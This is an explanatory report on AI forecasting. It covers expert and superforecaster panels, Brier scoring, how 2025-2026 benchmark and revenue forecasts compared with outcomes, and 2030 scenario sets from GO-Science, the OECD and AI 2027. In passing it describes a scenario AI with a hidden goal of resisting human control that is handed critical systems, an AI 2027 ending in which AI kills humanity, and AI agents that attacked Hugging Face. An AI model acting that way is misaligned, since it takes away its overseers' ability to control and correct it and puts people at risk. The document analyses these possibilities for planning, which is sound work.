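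Officials may not know how they themselves would react. Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should rely less on prediction and more on resilience, the ability to respond quickly to effects that nobody foresaw. This is good advice for problems that appear gradually, such as dependence on AI companions. It works less well when damage happens faster than governments can respond. For example, a retraining programme that takes four years to set up has to start before anyone knows which jobs will disappear.

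## What forecasters predicted and how they scored

There is no trend line for how cautious hospitals will be in 2030 or when economists will agree that AGI exists, so institutes ask people for their judgment on these questions. They also ask for short-range forecasts of test scores and revenue, and by late 2026 enough of those had reached their target dates to compare them with results.

### Collecting judgement and scoring it

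The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Unlike a survey, which questions a large group once, a panel returns to the same people with new questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 120 of the experts were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists and policy researchers.

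In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks, with incentives to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate numbers. Anyone can submit forecasts on the platform Metaculus. On a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent.

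The organiser then has to combine the answers. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

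Analysts have more choices to make when they combine forecasts of dates. In AI Impacts' surveys, each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a continuous curve to each researcher's answers and then merge the curves. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent but the median is 20. The year in which the group's combined forecast reaches 50 per cent therefore depends on which one the analyst uses.

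A single expert's range also understates the range of expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The standard deviation of the whole panel's forecasts is therefore about 1.4 times that of a typical member's.

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

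(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is q, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. She does best by stating what she believes, so exaggerating to attract attention costs her points.

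Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70 of every 100 events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. Measuring this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A prediction for 2050 can't be scored in time to help anyone decide whether to believe it.

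### Arrival dates from 2028 to 2098

LEAP asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did.

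The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability and the year 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

Newspapers tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which drops the condition. Without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The calculation is rough because it treats the panel's median answers as one person's.

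*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. They gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had put that date at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

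When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 median for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain a similar gap in the previous survey by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but the question was about when automation would be possible. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "tasks" makes people think of tests, while "occupations" makes them think of workers such as nurses.

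Even the form of the answer can affect a forecast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

| Question and date asked | Who answered | Even chance by |
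|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | About 1,800 users | August 2028 |
| AI Digest, machines better and cheaper at every task, around the start of 2025 | 421 mostly junior AI enthusiasts | 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | About 1,900 users | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, machines better and cheaper at every task, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | 2042 |
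| LEAP, AGI, assuming it comes before 2100, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| LEAP, same question | Experts | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation automatable, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | 2098 |

The forecasts in the second and fourth rows use the same definition and were made at nearly the same time, so most of the 12-year gap between them probably reflects who answered. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, recruited its forecasters through its newsletter and its followers on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

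The two Metaculus questions show how the definition affects the forecast date. Both depend on fixed lists of tests, but the later one includes a demonstration of robotic skill. LEAP's question requires AI to outperform good professionals in every office job, a condition missing from both Metaculus questions, which helps explain why their dates are so much earlier.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and another 19 per cent within three to five, a total of 65 per cent by 2031. The sample is small, but only an enormous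 sampling error could explain the gap between these answers and LEAP's 2050.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. The survey used a weaker definition, but its dates are close to those that AI Impacts and LEAP collected more than a decade later. This similarity is a reason not to interpret the recent movement in forecasts as steady convergence on the truth.

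### When a share is reported as a probability

The institute has also asked LEAP panellists about 2030 directly, using three scenarios labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The question, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quotes, was what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario, but the panellists had not been asked for that probability.

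The published average, that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, doesn't show how likely the experts think it is that most of the panel will choose it. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent would choose it, the chance of a majority would be zero. If every expert instead saw a 23 per cent chance that progress would be so fast that the whole panel chose "rapid", and otherwise expected nobody to, the average would be the same, but the chance of a majority would be 23 per cent.

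*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* treats the probability that progress will in fact be rapid, whatever the panel thinks, as a separate question. The objection is correct, and the institute reworded its report. LEAP's most quotable number about 2030 was 23 per cent, which isn't a probability. The objection doesn't affect the AGI dates, because for those the panellists gave a probability and a year.

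### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest's forecasters made predictions for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their medians with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55%, then 72% after OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
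| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on test scores. Their forecast was well below the actual result on Cybench but above it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores had stopped near 80 per cent, and doubted that faulty questions were responsible. But OpenAI's later audit found that about one problem in six had faulty tests, so the highest score a model could get honestly may have been only about 84 per cent. The forecast may therefore have been too high because of the faulty tests, rather than because the forecasters overestimated the models.

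Benjamin Todd was more critical of forecasters in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his own forecasts and other people's with about 18 months of results. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted then that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He reports actual scores of 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

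Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so these scores don't all come from the same version of the test. Nobody knows what the September models would have scored on the version Todd had in mind. His first forecast was still too low, because the score at the end of 2025 was already higher than the one he expected for the end of 2026. It is less certain how many years early AI reached his 2030 figure.

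Todd predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. By his account, AI reached 53 per cent a year before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute also concludes, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

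Todd is slightly too harsh on the time-horizon forecasts. He writes that most people expected an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median with more than seven months left, but not the experts' or superforecasters' medians.

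All three medians have probably turned out to be too low. METR's November measurements put the 50 per cent horizon at about a working week. If the 80 per cent horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models, it is now between four and ten hours, which makes Todd's own forecast of six hours look reasonable. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says it had reached $100 billion by July. That fits separate reports from Reuters, which put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times, which put OpenAI above $40 billion in August. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year by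 September.

The error was smaller for everyday use. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 per cent. According to Portfolio, LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the public expects 10 per cent. For the experts to be right, use would have to triple in four or five years, which is much slower than the growth in AI companies' revenue.

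Most forecasters also expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve less credit for this than it might seem, because someone who predicts every year that the economy will look much as it did last year is nearly always right. Still, many AI enthusiasts would have got it wrong. The AI Digest's forecasters, for example, expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

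Mathematics produced the largest misses. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7 per cent. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. If mathematicians accept either, Todd's Brier score on the question will be 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

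"Almost everyone" is still too strong. In mid-2025, a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave a 57 per cent chance that AI would reach 80 per cent by the end of 2026. Its traders were more optimistic than Todd and closer to the outcome.

### Where the errors came from

In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He blames part of his error on this compromise. For example, if task lengths double every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new, over 18 months they grow sixfold on the old trend or 23-fold on the new. A forecast halfway between the two in doublings would be about 12-fold growth, which is off by a factor of two whichever trend holds.

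Choosing a forecast between the two outcomes isn't foolish when both look equally likely, but it is a mistake to present 12-fold growth as the most likely result when neither theory predicted it. Giving a distribution with two peaks would have been more honest and more useful to anyone who had to prepare.

He also treated all percentage points as equal, an error that matters most when scores are very low. On FrontierMath it mattered less than the choice of starting point. Between December 2024 and December 2025 the record rose from 24 per cent, OpenAI's result for o3, to 40.7 per cent. Extending that rise for nine months gives 53 per cent by adding percentage points and 55 per cent by using the odds of success. Starting from 2 per cent, the record just before o3, the same two methods give 70 and 91 per cent. Only the 91 per cent forecast is close to the 94 per cent that Todd reports, and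 nobody could have known beforehand that o3's jump belonged in the trend.

An outdated starting point also explains much of the error in the revenue forecast. The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The AI Digest gave its forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The median forecast also implied 3.4-fold growth, while revenue actually grew 4.75-fold from the December figure, or 1.40 times as much. Multiplied together, the two errors give a factor of 1.9, which accounts for the whole gap between the forecast and the result.

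Some of LEAP's answers suggest that people expect trends to break soon without saying why. When the institute asked in April 2026, the 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that each doubling after December would take two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. The experts' two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody made both forecasts. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the experts' December figure, though, it would pass eight hours in September 2027.

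Forecasters also misjudged how companies would behave. Developers published their high scores on Cybench, though several of the AI Digest's participants had thought they would be reluctant to, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

### AI systems as forecasters

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to predict whether each advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear, and were scored on events after their training data ended.

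OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79 per cent of the time. On whether an advance would happen at all, all six models scored close to chance and worse than a forecaster who always answered no. Each model's predicted dates were also too late on average. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for one finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025.

The lateness is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and colleagues could include only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so a model with a sensible range of predicted dates for each would look late on average. Llama 3.3, an old model that was the worst at picking methods, scored best on dates, probably because its predicted dates tended to fall soon after its training data ended. The results on whether advances would happen are stronger evidence against the models. But all six models are weaker than those of late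 2026, and very narrow laboratory findings are a hard test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares how well language models, superforecasters and the public predict world events. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objects that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd. The complaint is fair, since a crowd's median usually beats most of the people in it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of a survey about AI forecasters made superforecasters sound more bullish about being replaced by AI than the full survey did.

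### How much to correct a forecast for 2030

Todd's comparison supports moving LEAP's dates somewhat earlier, but it contains much less evidence than one might expect from the number of missed forecasts.

The misses aren't independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all went to the same few models, and Epoch AI notes that scores on such tests tend to move together. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

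n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Forecasters who failed to foresee one thing, the success of reasoning models, would have missed all five.

Todd made the comparison in October 2026, but many of the forecasts were for the end of December. By October, a forecast could already have proved too low, but it couldn't be proved too high until the deadline. For example, his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be slightly too high. At the recent growth rate of 5.5-fold a year, revenue would rise from $100 billion in July to about $200 billion in December.

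The period also ended during very fast growth, and the questions could be settled within 18 months. Both conditions favour test scores and revenue. A similar audit of Elon Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars would support the opposite conclusion.

Todd's calibration is hard to judge from so few cases. The outcomes of three of his five LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and his other two forecasts were much too low. If those were 80 per cent ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about one time in four.

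Better evidence of a lasting bias comes from how forecasts change. If a group could predict that it would move its date earlier next year, it should move it now, so good forecasters' revisions shouldn't have a predictable direction. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier all three times it was revised. This isn't proof, because three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and each survey reached different people. But Metaculus users moved their date 30 years earlier between 2020 and 2026, which also suggests that they update too slowly.

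AI company leaders erred the other way. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen within six months, one should have expected it in six to 18. That could mean leaders are up to a year late, or that things take up to three times as long as they predict, and predictions with six-month deadlines can't show which is right. The difference matters a great deal for 2030. 80,000 Hours quotes Dario Amodei in January 2025 as confident that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, which means 2027 or the start of 2028. If leaders are up to a year late, that becomes the start of 2029 at the latest. If things take up to three times as long, it could be as late as 2034.

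Forecasters should probably move LEAP's dates earlier for work that a computer can check, because the eight-hour horizon that its experts expected in 2030 may already exist. There is no similar record for correcting forecasts of AI's effect on society, and the panel has hardly changed its mind about that effect. LEAP's experts rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 means the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Their average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026. They may be too slow again, or they may have decided that test scores are weak evidence about the economy. Because the question is about 2040, we won't know which for a long time.

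## Scenarios for 2030 and how they are built

Even if a government knew when AGI would arrive, it would still have to guess who would control it, how many people would lose their jobs and whether rival states would cooperate. Scenario writers try to describe these together. Some write several contrasting stories to cover a range of plausible futures, while others write one detailed story with specific dates.

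### From 32 combinations to five stories

Britain's Government Office for Science, or GO-Science for short, built its first set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with advice from more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They are how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives

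2⁵ = 32

combinations. Some make little sense, such as a world in which AI barely improves but companies trust it to run whole departments. To find these, the team used morphological analysis, which means testing each outcome against every other. This is quicker than judging 32 complete worlds. There are only 40 pairs of outcomes to consider, and ruling out one pair removes all eight combinations that contain it.

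Thirteen combinations survived. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each. Because the experts chose for contrast, the number of scenarios that include an event doesn't indicate how likely it is. If mass unemployment occurs in two of the five, that doesn't mean it has a 40 per cent chance of happening.

For the June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The ends of the scale are the plausible extremes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than in 2026. The Office rewrote every scenario but kept many of the old themes, and only Augmented Growth is entirely new.

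| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. For example, the Office gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the story but a 2 when comparing the new set with the old one.

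In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because chips and specialised data are in short supply and current model designs have limits. Investors lower their valuations of AI companies. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. The Open Frontier scenario has the same technology, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Cheap AI therefore spreads further and displaces more workers, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

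Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share the same level of technology, with AI able to automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. British growth falls even though firms become more productive, because people without wages buy less and much of the profit goes abroad.

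In Take-Off, AI systems automate much of the research that improves them and then, from 2029, outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China, and they give it control of critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

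None of the scenarios includes any action by the British government. The Office leaves it out so that departments can add their own policies and see where those policies fail. A department can also choose the future it would prefer and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. None of the scenarios is likely to come true as written, because a government facing recession-level unemployment would presumably respond.

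### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

The 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so they can't be confirmed in 2026, but parts of them can already be ruled out. In AI Disappoints, capabilities have improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors are looking for the next big thing. AI has already improved far more than that, though investors may still lose interest. The Office replaced this scenario with Slow Burn, explaining that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

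Other scenarios got individual developments right but combined them incorrectly. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, GO-Science expected misuse and accidents to cause serious harm after developers released powerful open-source models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, however, belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its leading models private. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, specialised systems automate jobs, but general-purpose models are doing this in programming, where AI has changed work most.

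Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge comes closest. In this scenario, one system may have become so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. METR already has a narrower version of this problem, because it is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models.

As a set, the scenarios have held up, in that nothing important about AI in late 2026 lies clearly outside their range. This was an easy test, because the capability scores run from 1 to 5 and almost any outcome would have fallen between them. A harder test is how well the scenarios combined the factors, and there the results are mixed.

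### Four speeds of progress

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, each with a historical comparison. The paths differ only in the speed of AI progress and leave out its social effects. The team interviewed nine technical experts and reviewed evidence up to October 2025. The last column of the table gives the length of software task that AI would succeed at half the time in mid-2030.

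| Path | Historical comparison | AI in 2030 | What people still do | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 | Resembles the best systems of 2025, still unreliable | Write detailed prompts, supply context, check the results | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | A useful assistant for well-defined computer tasks | Define the tasks and review important decisions | 2 days |
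| Progress Continues | Moore's law | Does many professional digital tasks that take a person about a month | Set goals and limits | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | The falling cost of DNA sequencing | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive abilities | Collaborate where necessary | Over a month |

Robots improve more slowly than software. They can handle only simple tasks in tightly controlled settings if progress stalls, and some complex tasks outside factories if it continues. Even if progress accelerates, they still mostly perform worse than people unless developers build them for a particular role.

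The task lengths come from a simple calculation. It starts with the 137 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 and a doubling time of seven months. Progress Stalls allows one more doubling, and Progress Continues keeps the seven months. In Progress Slows each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates each takes 10 per cent less time. If r is the ratio between one doubling time and the next, n doublings take

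T(n) = 7 · (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1) months

with r equal to 1.3 or 0.9. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10 per cent is "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30 per cent less time, AI would reach the level described in Progress Accelerates in 2027. If each took only 3 per cent less, it could take until 2034.

The days in the table are 24 hours long. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, so their 24 days are 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours. Anyone who reads them as eight-hour working days will underestimate the forecast by a factor of three.

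Other skills have different starting points and doubling times. The 2030 figure for using a computer to achieve a goal ranges from three minutes if progress stalls to over a month if it continues, because it started at under two minutes but was doubling every four months. The range for self-driving cars is narrower, from three hours to a day without human intervention.

The experts mostly expected an outcome between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they all considered a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four paths and conclude that the evidence doesn't rule out any of them.

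### Have events overtaken the slower paths?

In software, AI had already passed the Progress Stalls scenario for 2030 when the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The scenario gives a time horizon of four hours, and METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by December 2025.

Progress Slows is also close to being ruled out. If the calculation starts from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the three remaining paths reach about 9, 10.5 and 12 hours by 20 November 2026. They are still close together, as diverging curves usually are at the start. METR's measurements on that date were about 40 hours, or a working week. Progress Slows would not reach 40 hours until mid-2029, and would reach only 48 by mid-2030.

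The measured length is also more than three times that of the fastest path. Some of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent in January. Raising the fastest path by the same percentage gives about 18 hours, still less than half the measured length. The exact ratio means little, because METR has changed its tasks again and its margins of error are wide. But progress in software has clearly been faster than the OECD's middle path, and probably faster than its fastest one.

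However, the paths cover more than software. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also fit Progress Continues or better, but none of the six models that Hong tried on real office tasks met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Hobbs and colleagues anticipated uneven progress and added two variants to each path. In one, Digital-Only AI, systems improve rapidly at computer work but remain poor at physical tasks. This variant may describe 2030 better than any of the main paths.

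AI progress could still stall, but it would now stall at a higher level of capability than the Progress Stalls scenario describes. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. A planner should therefore discard the Progress Stalls description of software in 2030 but still allow for a stall.

The British scenarios are four months newer and start from a higher point, but AI is already catching up with the slowest of them. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 completes software and cybersecurity tasks that take an experienced person days. Models now succeed at week-long tasks about half the time. The Government Office for Science mentions tasks of a month or longer only in its middle trajectory. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working month by mid-2027. But the middle trajectory also requires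 errors to be rare, and a model that fails half the time is far from that.

### One story with dates: AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and tells a single history of the next few years, one period at a time. Its team, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described the first few months, asked what would plausibly follow, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and began again. They extended trends in computing power and AI capabilities, and ran about 25 war games, in which participants played governments, companies and AI systems, to see how people might react.

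In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in March 2027. Its AI systems then speed up their own development and, around the end of the year, become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, written later, the company slows down and people keep control.

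Giving dates lets people check a scenario's predictions. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They later put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent.

If the whole scenario ran at 65 per cent of its original pace, automated programming would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. At 70 to 90 per cent, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. In each case the delay would be a year at most, which matters little to anyone planning for 2030.

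But a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence that the later predictions are right. The early predictions mostly extend trends, while the later ones depend on AI dramatically speeding up AI research, which may happen later than the early pace suggests or not at all. A single percentage also hides errors in opposite directions. The predicted time horizon for the end of 2025 was much too long, but the predicted 2026 revenue for the leading AI company was much too low. And even authors who grade themselves honestly have to decide which predictions count.

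Kokotajlo had used the same method in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026 that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw that companies would build ever larger models and that chatbots would become popular. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to reshape politics, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this part got even the direction of change wrong.

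His predictions about the technology were impressive, but people remember the essay because it turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and a few would have come close by luck. The essay is better evidence that a careful writer can foresee five years of technical progress than that he will do it again. It also gives no reason to trust the political half of *AI 2027*, on which both endings depend.

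### Why detail makes a story convincing

Even experts can find a story more believable because of details that make it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the break, even though a break in relations is at least as likely as an invasion and a break together.

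*AI 2027* can have the same effect. A reader who doubts that a company could lose control of its AI may find that outcome more plausible after reading about stolen models, a race with China and a tense committee vote, even though none of those details is evidence that it will happen.

Defenders reply that nobody is supposed to believe every detail. The authors considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year for the main events, but most of their middle estimates were somewhat later. Writing out the steps also exposes contradictions that are easy to miss when a forecast gives only a date, such as a company that runs millions of AI researchers without enough chips. This is a good reason to write a detailed story, but the story can still convince readers too easily.

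The two endings of *AI 2027* help readers consider whether people will keep control of AI, but AI becomes superintelligent in both. A contrasting story would serve readers better by showing what the same years might look like if progress faltered.

### Choosing without probabilities

Scenarios without probabilities have a different weakness. Officials can't tell from them how much to spend on each possibility. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £5 billion of losses in a future like Transformation Economy, but would be wasted otherwise. It is worth the money if that future has a probability above 20 per cent. The minister has to decide whether the probability is above or below that threshold, though she doesn't need an exact figure.

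The Government Office for Science replies that this is deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve it. A made-up number might also look more reliable than it is. Officials can instead look for policies that work in every scenario, but many important decisions, including this one, have no such option.

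Officials supply the missing probabilities when they use the scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. This choice is defensible after the advances of 2026, but it gives slow progress zero weight in the exercise, and a hospital that buys expensive AI systems on that basis could regret it. The department would have done better to give a rough probability of a slowdown and explain its estimate, so that others could challenge it.

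### The futures that authors leave out

A set of scenarios covers only some possible futures, though readers can easily mistake it for a complete list. In 2023, GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to limit the risks and secure the benefits. The 2026 edition filled that gap with Augmented Growth but lost the combination of high capability and low use. The 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI had the highest capability score, 5, but scored only 2 for use. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption.

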